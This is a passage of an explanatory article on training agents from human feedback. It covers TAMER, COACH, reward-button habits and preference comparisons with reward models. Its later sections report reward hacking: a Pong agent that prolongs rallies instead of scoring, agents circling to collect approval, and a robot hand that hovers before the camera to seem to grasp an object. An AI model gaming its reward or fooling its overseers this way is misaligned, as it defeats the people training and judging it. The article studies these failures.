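| Look away | Turn to face the opposite direction without moving forward | 5.9 | 7.9 |
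| Toy tantrum | Stay still if the object is near its front, otherwise turn from side to side | 4.7 | 6.9 |
| Magnetic control | Move as if an object behind it were pushing it away, otherwise stay still | 7.3 | 16.4 |

Using the same algorithm, the robot learned to approach the object in one session and turn away from it in another. The trainer changed only his feedback and where he put the object. A hand-written reward function would have needed new code for each behaviour. Advocates of feedback promise owners of household robots this ability to teach new behaviours without changing the software.

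The times cover only the successful sessions. The last four behaviours may have taken less time than the first because the trainer had half a day's more practice and a better teaching strategy by then, and because the researchers had fixed a fault in the set-up.

The trainer was Knox, the paper's first author and one of TAMER's inventors, so the experiment shows that the method is flexible but gives little evidence about whether an ordinary owner could use it. The lay trainers worked only on the games, where the researchers set the objective, and only Knox taught freely chosen behaviours. None of these experiments had a lay person teach a physical robot a behaviour they had thought of themselves.

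### When the trainer and the robot have different information

Even Knox had trouble at first. Nearly all the sessions that failed did so because he was wrong about what the robot was sensing or doing. Knox and colleagues call this a problem of *transparency* and found two main causes.

The more common cause was the tracking system. Infrared cameras located the object, and when it left their range, the software kept using its last known position. Suppose the cameras lose the object when it is straight ahead of the robot, and the trainer then carries it round to the robot's left. The robot moves forward, and the trainer, correctly seeing that it should turn, presses the disapproval button. Because the software still places the object straight ahead, it records that moving forward is bad in that position, which is the opposite of what the trainer wants to teach. The researchers added an alarm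 that sounded whenever the cameras lost the object, and Knox then taught the remaining four behaviours in four consecutive sessions.

The other cause was timing. When Nexi switched actions, its motors needed time to change speed, so the new action began in the software before anyone could see it. A trainer who responds to the visible movement may credit the wrong action, even if the estimate of human reaction time is correct. The researchers made each action last longer, 2.5 seconds for turns and 1.5 seconds for the others, which gave the trainer time to see it and respond but made the robot slower.

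These faults are more worrying for end users than for researchers. Knox could diagnose the problem because he knew how the tracking worked, but an owner would see only that the robot got worse with teaching, and might respond with more of the same feedback. Such problems are also mostly absent from simulations, where the screen can show the trainer exactly what the software receives, so training may work less well on physical robots than it did in Tetris and mountain car.

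One remedy is for the system to show more of its internal state. *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward* (Li, Whiteson and colleagues, 2015) starts from the idea that trainer and system should each communicate with the other. In earlier work from this group, TAMER systems displayed either their confidence in each action or a summary of their past performance. Knox and colleagues report that these displays changed how much feedback people gave and how well the systems learned. Knox and colleagues also planned to have Nexi signal an action before taking it, so that the trainer could veto a harmful movement.

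Another option is to restrict what the trainer sees. Knox and colleagues cite an experiment by Crick and others in which people steered a robot while seeing only what its sensors detected. They did the task worse than people with an ordinary video feed, but the robot learned more from their examples.

### What immediate approval leaves out

Choosing the action with the highest predicted feedback is equivalent to reinforcement learning with a discount factor of 0, and leaves the trainer to consider each action's future effects. Knox and Stone found that most earlier projects also discounted future rewards heavily, with factors between 0.7 and 0.9. With coded rewards, researchers normally use about 0.9 or higher. One earlier project used 0.99, but its time steps were 5 milliseconds long, so a reward one second away counted for only about 13% of its value.

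The drawback is that the trainer has to teach the route as well as the destination. A TAMER system can learn to turn left at a particular corner, but a single reward at the end cannot teach it to reach the kitchen. Knox and Stone say that the trainer must "micromanage" the system. If an owner has taught a robot to carry plates round the left side of the table, and a guest blocks that side with a chair, nothing in the robot's training leads it to try the right side.

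Knox and Stone tested a case like this with workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers taught a simulated robot to find water in a maze of 30 squares, using a version of TAMER that could plan ahead. Reaching the water sent the robot back to the start. Different groups trained robots with different discount factors. The researchers then blocked the best route two squares before the water and tested the robots that had learned the task. With a discount factor of 0.99, 9 of 19 robots found another way, compared with 1 of 14 at 0.9 and none at lower values. When the researchers started the robots from each of ten squares off the usual route, 18 of the 19 robots with a discount factor of 0.99 reached the water every time.

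So button presses can convey a goal as well as a list of correct moves, at least in a small maze. Making use of this is harder, because in tasks that end at the goal, frequent praise along the way can lead a far-sighted robot to go round in circles collecting approval. Planning also takes a lot of computation. In the maze, the software could recalculate the value of every square about 40 times per step, which is impossible in a real kitchen. When Knox and Stone switched to a method better suited to large tasks, which concentrates on squares near the robot, the median time to first reach the water rose from 70 steps to 250. In 2013, Knox and colleagues still considered ordinary TAMER better than any far-sighted alternative for many complex tasks.

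### From hand-picked features to images

Early versions of TAMER depended on experts to summarise each situation in a few numbers. In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) removed much of that work by using a deep neural network as the reward model, so the system could learn from images. They tested it on the Atari game Bowling, where each state consisted of two screen images with 51,200 pixels in total. A 15-minute session produced roughly 1,000 feedback signals, which is very little data for a neural network. So before anyone gave feedback, they trained part of the network on images from random play to compress each state into 100 numbers. They also stored every piece of feedback and reused it many times.

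They assumed that feedback could come anywhere from 0.2 to 4 seconds after the behaviour. At about 20 steps per second, each press applies to about 76 steps, so individual labels are imprecise, but the network can average over many presses.

Nine people each played two games of Bowling, practised giving feedback for 10 minutes, and then trained a system for 15 minutes. All nine systems ended up at least as good as their trainers, and six were better. The systems' average score passed the trainers' average after 7 minutes of training and a professional game tester's after 15. The original TAMER, trained by five people, learned nothing useful from the images. Two leading algorithms that learned from the game's score also failed to learn to play well in 15 minutes, and had done poorly in earlier work even after 50 to 100 million steps.

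This is some of the best evidence that people can judge what they cannot do well themselves, but Bowling suits the method unusually well. The player positions the ball, releases it and can make it spin once, so a viewer can easily tell good moves from bad ones. The score, however, arrives too rarely to help an algorithm much. Warnell and colleagues chose the game because score-based algorithms did poorly at it, and it was the only game they tested.

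### Approval in current robot training

Researchers still build on TAMER, mostly by adding to what a button press can convey. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) criticises an earlier system, GUIDE, because its results depended heavily on who gave the feedback. Trainers who were stronger in certain cognitive skills produced much better systems. This weakens the claim that judging takes little skill and fits the gap between the best and worst mountain car trainers. *Pref-GUIDE* converts the scores a person gives within a short period into comparisons, because the person's standards may change over a longer one. *CueLearner* (2025) keeps the simple buttons but uses them to indicate how an action should change, which is more informative than "bad" and doesn't require the trainer to know the best action.

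The delay problem also remains. *Feedback Manipulation Regularization* (2026) compares windows of 300, 600 and 1,000 milliseconds for assigning feedback in a simulated task, and reports success rates of 69%, 71% and 76%. The results varied so much between runs that these differences may be noise. If so, the exact length of the window matters less than the care taken in choosing it would suggest, at least for that task.

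Approval is now usually one of several things a physical robot learns from. *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025), a survey, treats TAMER as an early example of evaluative feedback and calls combining such feedback with corrections promising. *USER* (2026), a system for training robots in the real world, uses only occasional human rewards to teach a robot to tighten a cap. For inserting a peg, a model trained to recognise success can replace the person, and it worked about as well as human labels. The person can reward an outcome, which TAMER's trainers could not do.

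The Nexi study had no non-expert participants, but non-experts now take part in experiments on physical robots. In *BlenDAgger* (2026), 14 people with almost no experience of controlling a robot arm tried two ways of intervening to correct a robot arm's movements. The researchers asked participants what giving corrections was like, but did not retrain the robot on those corrections during the two-hour sessions, partly for lack of time. Correcting a movement requires a person to know how to do the task as well as how to judge it.

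## How people use a reward button

Experiments with ordinary trainers suggest that neither TAMER nor conventional reinforcement learning quite captures how people use a reward button. TAMER treats a press as a fixed judgement, and conventional reinforcement learning treats it as reward to accumulate. But people also press the button to suggest what should happen next or to encourage the system, and their standards change as the system improves. An algorithm that treats these presses as a reward function can learn behaviour no trainer wanted, such as pacing back and forth beside the goal.

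### Teaching a robot to bake a cake

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. The robot stood between a shelf, a table and an oven. It could turn, pick things up, put them down and use one object on another. To finish, it had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them with a spoon, transfer the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. The kitchen had about 10,000 possible states. Some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, ended the attempt with an automatic penalty.

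Participants could drag the mouse up at any time to send a positive message or down to send a negative one, on a scale from −1 to 1. They could also click on an object to show that the message was about that object, but they could not tell the robot what to do. The learning algorithm ignored the choice of object, which the researchers included only to see what people were trying to communicate. The algorithm was Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the return from each action in each state, and it used a discount factor of 0.75.

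People trained the robot for as long as they felt necessary and earned between $5 and $10, depending on how much of the task it could then do alone. All but one succeeded. Their ratings of their own experience with machine learning varied widely and averaged 3.7 out of 7, so not all were novices.

The instructions described the messages as feedback, but many participants used them as guidance. In interviews, many said they had clicked on an object to show the robot what to use next. The logs support this. Feedback on the past should be about the object the robot has just used, but for eight people, fewer than half of the object messages were. Fifteen of the 18 participants also praised an empty bowl or tray on the shelf while the robot was facing it. Thomaz and colleagues argue that this praise could only be guidance, because an empty bowl on the shelf is not an achievement.

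Q-learning cannot distinguish praise meant to guide the next action from a reward for the last one. Suppose the robot has just put the flour back on the shelf by mistake, and the trainer praises the bowl to suggest picking it up. The algorithm treats the praise as a reward for putting the flour back.

Participants also favoured praise, and on average 69.8% of their messages were positive. Most already favoured positive messages in the first quarter of training, well before the robot behaved correctly, so its improvement does not explain the bias. Some said they believed it would learn better from praise. Participants may instead have given up on criticism because the robot did not visibly react to it. The study cannot separate these explanations. Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, found the same bias in records of 46 people who had trained TAMER systems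 on Tetris or mountain car. Forty-five gave more positive than negative reward in total, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris trainers gave more praise than criticism even though their programs could not clear ten lines per game.

The kitchen trainers also changed their methods as they learned how the robot behaved. The number of messages per action rose over the first three quarters of training, although the researchers had expected it to fall. Participants said they sent more messages once they realised these were helping, even though the robot showed no immediate response. Many also tried object messages early on, then stopped when they correctly concluded that these had no special effect. People were therefore good at working out how the robot learned, but their feedback still did not suit Q-learning, which benefits more from early rewards than from late ones.

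### The same step, praised or scolded

The kitchen study showed that the amount of feedback changes during training. MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether the sign of the feedback changes too, with Mechanical Turk workers and a virtual dog. The dog had to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. The researchers told each participant that earlier training had left their dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed examples. Bad dogs walked straight across the green squares, alright dogs avoided them by a needlessly long route, and good dogs took the shortest permitted route.

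Participants then scored every step for three walks, on a slider that ran from −50 (scolding and a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats). The dog did not actually learn. In the first two walks it behaved as badly or as well as its label, and in the third it always took the alright route. The researchers compared the scores for the first step of the third walk, which was the same step in every group:

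| Behaviour in the first two walks | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

Three groups of participants gave feedback on the same step by a dog. They tended to praise the step if the dog had behaved badly before and scold it otherwise. No single reward function can describe the feedback from all three groups, because it would give the step the same score in each. TAMER's reward model has the same limitation.

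MacGlashan and colleagues infer that feedback signals improvement on what the learner currently does. Reinforcement learning already has a quantity for this, the *advantage function*:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

Here $\pi$ is the learner's current policy, and $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under that policy. $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the learner takes action $a$ first and then follows the policy. The advantage of the action is the difference, $Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$.

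Suppose the first step commits the dog to a route, and crossing the green squares is worth 0, the long route 6 and the best route 10. The first step of the long route then has an advantage of 6 for a bad dog, 0 for an alright dog and −4 for a good one. Advantage also explains why trainers often ease off once a behaviour is reliable. As the learner adopts a good action, $V$ rises to equal $Q$ and the advantage shrinks to zero.

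The dog experiment only partly fits this formula. An alright dog that repeats its usual step should score about 0, but participants scolded it. The good dog's lapse should have drawn the harshest response, but its mean score was milder than the alright dog's. That difference was not statistically significant. Participants may have expected two rounds of training to help, and punished the lack of progress. The experiment shows convincingly that feedback depends on earlier behaviour, but the claim that it follows the advantage function is an approximation that the data do not really test.

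### COACH

The algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues built on this idea is COACH, short for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. In an actor-critic method, one component (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates how much better or worse than expected each one turned out. COACH has no software critic and uses the person's feedback instead. When the trainer gives feedback $f$ on action $a$ in state $s$, the policy's adjustable numbers $\theta$ change by

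$$\Delta\theta = \alpha f\,\frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(s,a)}{\pi_\theta(s,a)}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the change, $\pi_\theta(s,a)$ is the probability of choosing the action, and $\nabla_\theta$ gives the direction in which that probability rises fastest. Praise makes the action more likely, criticism makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. Dividing by the probability stops frequent actions from gaining ground merely because they attract more feedback.

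If the feedback equals the advantage on average, the policy converges to a local optimum, where no small change would improve it. The proof also holds if the trainer adds the same amount to the score of every action in a given situation, so steady encouragement or severity would average out. The scolding of the alright dogs might therefore be harmless if participants would have been equally severe about the dog's other options, which the experiment did not measure.

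In practice, COACH also has to allow for the delay before a person presses the button, so it assigns each press to what the robot was doing about 0.2 seconds earlier and spreads some of the credit over the decisions before that. The researchers tested it on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. The robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, and one of the researchers trained it with a games controller whose buttons gave +1, +4 or −1. It learned five behaviours involving a ball and a cylinder, each in under two minutes.

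TAMER learned the three simplest behaviours but failed at the two that built on earlier lessons, and the researchers devised a test that shows why. They used many rapid presses of the reward button to teach the robot to stay still when it saw the ball, and they also taught it to move forward when it saw only the cylinder. When both objects were in view, the robot correctly stayed still. The trainer rewarded this with a single press, and the robot then moved forward.

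TAMER used each press to correct its estimate of the trainer's feedback. If the model predicted 5 for staying still and 2 for moving forward (invented numbers), a press worth 1 for staying still would lower the first prediction, possibly below the second. A trainer who praises less as the robot improves can therefore erase what the robot has learned. With COACH, any praise for staying still makes staying still more likely.

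The comparison is limited as evidence about end users because the trainer was a co-author who deliberately used strategies that COACH supports, and the researchers designed the image features by hand. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) removed the need for hand-designed features. Its neural network version of COACH learned tasks in the video game Minecraft from raw images after 10 to 15 minutes of feedback.

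### Why an agent may circle instead of finishing

TAMER and COACH assign different meanings to a press, but neither adds presses up over time. Adding them up causes a separate problem, even when every press is sensible.

Suppose an agent is in a straight corridor, four steps from a goal that ends the task. The trainer gives +1 for each step towards the goal and −0.5 for each step away. Walking straight to the goal earns 4. Stepping forward and back earns 0.5 per round, so after nine rounds the agent has 4.5. With no discounting and no time limit, the agent maximizes its total reward by never reaching the goal. Knox and Stone call a loop with positive total reward a *positive circuit*.

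Discounting can remove the incentive. Consider the decision on the last square before the goal. Finishing earns 1 and ends the task. Stepping back and forth forever earns −0.5, then 1, then −0.5 and so on, which is worth

$$\frac{\gamma - 0.5}{1 - \gamma^2}$$

This exceeds 1 when the discount factor $\gamma$ is above about 0.82. A second remedy is to make the task *continuing*, so that reaching the goal sends the agent back to the start with more steps to earn from. An agent that keeps finishing then earns 1 on every step, worth $1/(1-\gamma)$ in total:

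| Discount factor | Finish, and the task ends | Step back and forth forever | Finish repeatedly in a continuing task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0.57 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 2.1 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 24.6 | 100 |

A trainer could also give a bigger reward at the goal, but at a discount factor of 0.99 it would have to equal about 25 ordinary presses, which few people would guess.

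Knox and Stone found that circuits are common. They took reward models from 19 people who had trained TAMER on mountain car and ran a standard algorithm on each model with different discount factors, stopping each attempt after 400 steps. At a discount factor of 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, and at 0.99, 18 did. The agents still collected more predicted approval, which they were maximising, per attempt than they did at a discount factor of 0.

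Those 19 people had trained a system that considered only immediate approval, and they might have pressed the button differently for one that also considered future approval. So Knox and Stone had 42 other people train agents live in the 30-square maze, with different discount factors and with each attempt ending at the water. Success fell as the discount factor rose. Of the 42 reward models, 35 contained at least one positive circuit. Some trainers tried to adapt. At a discount factor of 0, every trainer gave more positive than negative reward, while at 0.99 and above most gave more negative. But half of the trainers who gave mostly negative reward still left a positive circuit for the agent to exploit.

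When the researchers made the maze a continuing task, success no longer depended much on the discount factor, as long as it was below 1. They could therefore use a factor of 0.99 to test whether robots would find a way around a blocked route.

Making every reward negative would also stop an agent from lingering, but it works only if every way an attempt can end is good. Knox and Stone used a maze with a pit closer to the start than the water, and falling into the pit also ended the attempt. If every step in that maze earns the same penalty, an agent minimises its total penalty by heading for the pit.

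*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) shows that positive circuits, loops that earn more reward than punishment, can arise even when trainers aren't generous. In the study, 39 people scored single steps by 24 virtual dogs, which were supposed to follow a path to a house and stay out of a garden. Rewards and punishments balanced almost exactly overall, yet 36 of the 39 gave scores that contained a positive circuit, judged partly by what they themselves said a dog would find worthwhile. One loop went along the path, through the garden and back to the start. Trainers scolded the dog for entering the garden, but they also praised its progress when it left the garden or walked along the path, as most people would expect a good teacher to do, and the praise outweighed the scolding.

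Ho and colleagues tested whether trainers would fix the circling by noticing it and cutting their praise. Each of 180 people trained one simulated dog over ten rounds. Some dogs maximised the sum of rewards, and others treated each reward as evidence of which action the trainer considered correct. Both kinds learned to stay on the path, but the reward-maximising dogs generally failed to go into the house. Their trainers did not reduce praise for the intermediate steps any more than the other trainers did. In simulations, a teacher who rewarded only arrival and punished detours succeeded with every type of dog.

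Knox and Stone's trainers became harsher with far-sighted agents, so people can adapt to some extent, but neither study suggests that designers can count on it. This makes sense if people teach machines much as they teach one another. *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) reports that people treat punishment as a signal to interpret, and expect a harmless punishment with a clear message to work as well as a harmful one.

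### What an algorithm has to assume

A press carries no label that explains it, so every algorithm has to assume what the trainer meant:

| Assumed meaning of praise | Example | Trainer who breaks the assumption | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income to add up | Q-learning | Praises each bit of progress | The agent circles |
| A fixed score for the action | TAMER | Praises less as the learner improves | The agent forgets |
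| A sign that the action is correct | Advise | Praises a poor action because it is an improvement | The agent settles for the poor action |
| Improvement on current behaviour | COACH | Misjudges what the learner usually does | The agent changes in the wrong direction |

Advise, which Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019) describe in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, allows for human error. It assumes that each "right" or "wrong" label is accurate with probability $C$. If an action has received $\Delta$ more "right" than "wrong" labels, the probability that it is correct is

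$$\frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}$$

With $C$ at 0.8, three "right" labels give a probability of about 0.98 that the action is right. This works well if the trainer's mistakes are random. But a trainer might praise a dog three times for taking the long route because it used to behave worse. Those labels are not random mistakes, and they make the algorithm almost certain that the long route is best.

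Guidance breaks all four assumptions because it concerns an action the system has not taken yet. With COACH, the trainer also cannot see the policy and has to estimate it from behaviour. After a lucky run, a trainer may think the robot is better than it is and give negative feedback for a real improvement.

Zhang and colleagues report that, in tests with simulated feedback, whether these algorithms converged depended critically on whether the feedback was of the assumed kind. Choosing the most realistic assumption would help, but trainers differ. Ho and colleagues grouped their 39 participants by scoring pattern and found that 15 rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones, while 16 mostly rewarded the dog for being on the path, whichever way it was walking. In the corridor, a trainer from the second group would give +1 for steps in both directions. Making the task continuing would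 then no longer help, because pacing would earn as much as finishing. TAMER would have no basis for choosing a direction.

One response is to let the algorithm infer each trainer's habits. SABL, an algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues discuss, learns how often a trainer gives explicit praise or criticism, though it still assumes that feedback does not depend on the learner's current behaviour. Another response is to give guidance its own channel, so that a trainer can point at the bowl without praising it.

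Designers can also tell trainers how to use the button, and Zhang and colleagues note that instructions change the feedback people give. An instruction such as "Reward the dog only when it reaches the house" would remove most circuits. But end users would then have to reason about sums of rewards, and the Hungry Thirsty experts made mistakes doing that.

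## A simulated backflip learned from comparisons

People who train a system with reward buttons tend to praise too freely and to change their standards as the system improves. These habits affect comparisons less, because a generous trainer and a strict one can still agree on which of two attempts was better. Christiano and colleagues used comparisons in 2017, and developers now train chat assistants on human preferences with methods descended from that work.

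Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that non-experts could use to teach tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but not necessarily demonstrate it. It also had to work on large problems without taking up much of anyone's time. COACH learned only while a person was training it, whereas in Christiano and colleagues' method people judged less than 1% of the agent's behaviour and a reward model scored the rest.

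### From a choice to a reward

Three processes run in parallel:

1. The agent acts, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to increase the total predicted reward.
2. The software picks pairs of short clips from the agent's behaviour and asks the trainer which is better.
3. Supervised learning adjusts the reward model to fit the trainer's choices.

The clips last one to two seconds. The trainer can choose either clip, call a tie, or answer "can't tell", in which case the software discards the pair. Because the trainer judges a recording, the software doesn't need to work out which action a late button press referred to.

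TAMER used its reward model to pick the action with the most immediate approval. Here the agent adds up predicted rewards over time, with a discount factor of 0.99 or 0.995, so the sums have to mean something. Christiano and colleagues therefore fitted the model to sums from the start. They assumed that the probability of preferring clip $\sigma^1$ to clip $\sigma^2$ depends on the total reward in each:

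$$\hat{P}[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o_t^1, a_t^1)}{\exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o_t^1, a_t^1) + \exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o_t^2, a_t^2)}$$

Here $\hat{r}$ is the reward model, and $o_t$ and $a_t$ are what the agent observed and did at step $t$ of a clip. This equation is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which dates from 1952. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' ratings predicts how likely each is to win.

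Suppose each clip has three steps. The reward model gives the steps of the first clip 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, which add up to 1.2, and those of the second 0.1, 0.1 and 0, which add up to 0.2. The predicted probability that the trainer prefers the first clip is

$$\frac{e^{1.2}}{e^{1.2} + e^{0.2}} = \frac{3.32}{3.32 + 1.22} \approx 0.73$$

People also make mistakes unrelated to how close the clips are in total reward. The researchers therefore assumed that trainers answer at random 10% of the time, which changes the prediction to $0.9 \times 0.73 + 0.1 \times 0.5$, or about 0.71. The correction matters more when one clip is clearly better. If the totals differ by 10, the formula alone gives the worse clip about a one in 22,000 chance of being chosen, so a single accidental choice would have a large effect on the reward model. With the correction, the chance is about one in 20.

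Training reduces the following loss, summed over all the comparisons:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum \left( \mu_1 \log \hat{P}[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] + \mu_2 \log \hat{P}[\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1] \right)$$

If the trainer chose the first clip, $\mu_1$ is 1 and $\mu_2$ is 0. For a tie, both are 0.5. In the example, the loss is 0.35 if the trainer prefers the first clip, as predicted, and 1.23 if they prefer the second. One comparison cannot show which step made a clip better, but similar steps appear in many clips, and the model's rewards have to fit all the choices.

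The formula uses only the difference between two totals, so adding 5 to the reward for every step would not change its predictions for clips of equal length. In a task that can end, however, it could completely change the agent's behaviour. An agent that earns at least 5 per step has a reason never to finish, like the agents that circled beside the goal. Christiano and colleagues removed early endings from the robot tasks and hid the end of each Atari game from the agent because an ending can reveal information about the task, such as that falling over is bad. These changes should also make the arbitrary constant harmless.

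"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" used comparisons instead of scores because people's comparisons were much more consistent. In tests with computer-generated feedback, comparisons also worked much better than scores on the robot tasks, though neither was consistently better on Atari. Comparing clips worked better than comparing single frames, which would have required many more comparisons to get the same results.

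The researchers trained three reward models on different samples of the data and showed people the pairs of clips for which the models' predictions differed most. They called this method a crude approximation, and in some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random.

### Games and robots with a hidden score

The first tests used tasks that already had a coded reward, which the researchers hid from the agent and used only to measure the results. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of each task, then compared hundreds or thousands of pairs of clips, spending three to five seconds on each pair. Each experiment took 30 minutes to 5 hours of human time. The researchers also ran the method with a synthetic trainer, a program that always chose the clip with the higher coded reward.

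On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match reinforcement learning with the true reward. Human comparisons ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, except on one task, where they worked better. With 1,400 synthetic comparisons, agents did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the reward model also rewarded behaviour that usually leads to success, which made the task easier to learn.

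The seven Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 comparisons each:

| Task | Result with human feedback | Suggested reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ant (robot) | Clearly better than synthetic feedback | Contractors preferred clips where the robot was upright, which helped it learn |
| Enduro (car racing) | Better than the same algorithm trained on the game's score | People rewarded any progress towards passing a car, while random exploration rarely gets past one |
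| Qbert (puzzle game) | Never completed the first level | Short clips of the game are confusing |
| Most Atari games | Similar to synthetic feedback or slightly worse | Mistakes, disagreement between contractors, and uneven timing of their work |

The human results come from a single run per task, so small differences mean little. One of the researchers also stood in for the contractors on two of the eight robot tasks.

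The researchers estimated that 5,000 comparisons would take about five hours and cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing. That is cheap for a laboratory, but few owners would spend five hours comparing clips to teach a household robot one task.

### Someone else's task

The short descriptions specified much of what the tasks required. For Ant, contractors had to prefer an upright robot, then a higher one if neither was upright, and use speed to the right as the tie-breaker. For Reacher, a robot arm that should stay close to a red dot, they had to prefer a clip in which the arm stayed at a medium distance throughout to one in which it was near for part of the clip and far for the rest. The researchers had already worked out this rule for adding up performance over time and written it in English. Most of the Hungry Thirsty experts overlooked this part of reward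 design.

The contractors were therefore judging a task that someone else had defined. The results show that people who don't know the algorithm can convey a stated objective by comparing clips. These results provide much less evidence about whether a robot's owner, with no instructions, could work out what they want and judge it consistently across 700 pairs.

Comparing clips also misses anything a viewer can't see. The original robot tasks included a penalty for large motor forces, which the researchers removed because people could not see those forces. An owner who cared about battery life or motor wear couldn't express that by choosing between clips.

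### The backflip

No reward function existed for the backflip. Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, learned it from 900 comparisons in less than an hour of the trainer's time, and could then perform one flip after another, landing upright each time. Another robot learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons. The Enduro agent learned from about 1,300 comparisons to stay level with other cars instead of passing them, though changes in the background disrupted this behavior.

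OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which announced the work, compares the learned backflip with one from a reward function that the team wrote by hand. With shorter names for its variables, the function is

$$r = \omega\,(1 + 0.3h + 0.1p + 0.05v)$$

where $\omega$ is the speed of backward rotation, $h$ is the robot's height, $p$ measures how hard the motors push the joints in the direction they are already moving, and $v$ is backward speed. It took two hours to write. The robot did learn to flip, but OpenAI calls the result "a lot less elegant" than the one trained on comparisons. The formula has no term for landing upright, which may be part of the reason.

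This comparison is unusually close to a direct test, because the same team specified the same task with human feedback and with a hand-written reward function. But the evidence is one pair of videos with no common measure, judged by the people who invented the feedback method. These experts were also able to write a short reward formula that worked. Feedback saved them about an hour and produced a flip they judged better-looking.

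Someone who cannot program would have more to gain, but the experiment didn't test this. As with TAMER, only the method's inventors used it to teach new behaviours, and they gave the feedback for all three themselves. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) obscure this in *Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's announcement of the same work. They write that 30 minutes of feedback from a non-expert is sometimes enough, including for "teaching it entirely new complex behaviours", and give the backflip as an example.

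### What happens when feedback stops early

Christiano and colleagues also removed parts of their method one at a time to see which ones mattered. In one version, they collected all the comparisons at the beginning of training, so the agent then kept practising against a reward model that no longer changed.

In Pong, a simple table tennis game, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not try to score. It repeated the same sequence of moves to keep rallies going indefinitely. This was reward hacking, and human error did not cause it, because the comparisons came from the synthetic trainer, which always preferred the clip with the higher true reward.

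An agent new to Pong misses most balls and seldom wins a point, so early clips contain plenty of evidence that missing is bad and very little about winning. Leike and colleagues explain that as the agent explores further, the reward model has to estimate rewards for situations that nobody has judged. If it overestimates the reward for one of them, the agent learns to seek it out.

*Offline* feedback is collected once, before the policy starts to change. In the full method, trainers gave feedback *online*, meaning that they continued as the policy changed. For the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons came from an untrained policy and the rest came during training, at a gradually falling rate. A trainer who saw an endless rally beside a winning shot would choose the winning shot, and the reward model would change accordingly. This works only if the trainer can see the problem. OpenAI reports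 that a robot hand learned to hover between the camera and an object so that the hand seemed to be grasping the object.

### Why an accurate reward model can produce a bad policy

The Pong failure can happen even when the reward model passes an ordinary accuracy test. Suppose an early player produces three kinds of clip, in these invented proportions:

| What happens in the clip | Share of early clips | True reward | Predicted reward |
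|---|---|---|---|
| The agent misses the ball | 80% | −1 | −1 |
| The agent returns the ball | 19% | 0 | 0.1 |
| The agent wins the point | 1% | 1 | 0 |

The model makes only one ranking mistake, which is to place returning the ball above winning the point. If the test draws random pairs of early clips and ignores pairs whose two clips are of the same kind, this mistake affects about 1% of the remaining pairs, so the model is about 99% accurate. But an agent that maximises the predicted reward will return the ball forever and never try to win.

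*Regret* measures the damage. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, adapt a definition from earlier work, including a paper by Fluri and colleagues. Leaving out a limit on how far the policy may move from its starting point, it is

$$\text{regret} = \frac{J_{\text{best}} - J(\pi)}{J_{\text{best}} - J_{\text{worst}}}$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the true reward that policy $\pi$ earns on average, and the other two terms are the highest and lowest that any policy could earn. The endless rally earns 0 on a scale from −1 to 1, so its regret is 0.5. The reward model is wrong about 1% of the test pairs, yet the policy loses half of what was at stake. This is an *error-regret mismatch*. The title of Fluri and colleagues' paper states the problem directly: low training error does not guarantee low regret.

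The mismatch arises because training error averages over the behaviour in the data, while regret depends on the behaviour the policy ends up with. A mistake that is rare in the data can therefore become the only thing the agent does.

More comparisons of the same kind may not solve the problem. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) show in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that training can miss the best policy even with unlimited data if the reward model is not flexible enough to match human judgement everywhere. Such a model becomes as accurate as it can be on the behaviour in the data, at the expense of accuracy on other behaviour, and the policy then shifts towards that other behaviour during training.

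One remedy is to reuse old comparisons but give more weight to those that resemble the current policy's behaviour. If both items in a pair are now twice as likely as when the trainer judged them, the pair counts four times as much. This improved results on summarisation and chatbot tasks without new feedback. It would help little in Pong if the early player had never won a point, because there would be no relevant comparisons to reweight.

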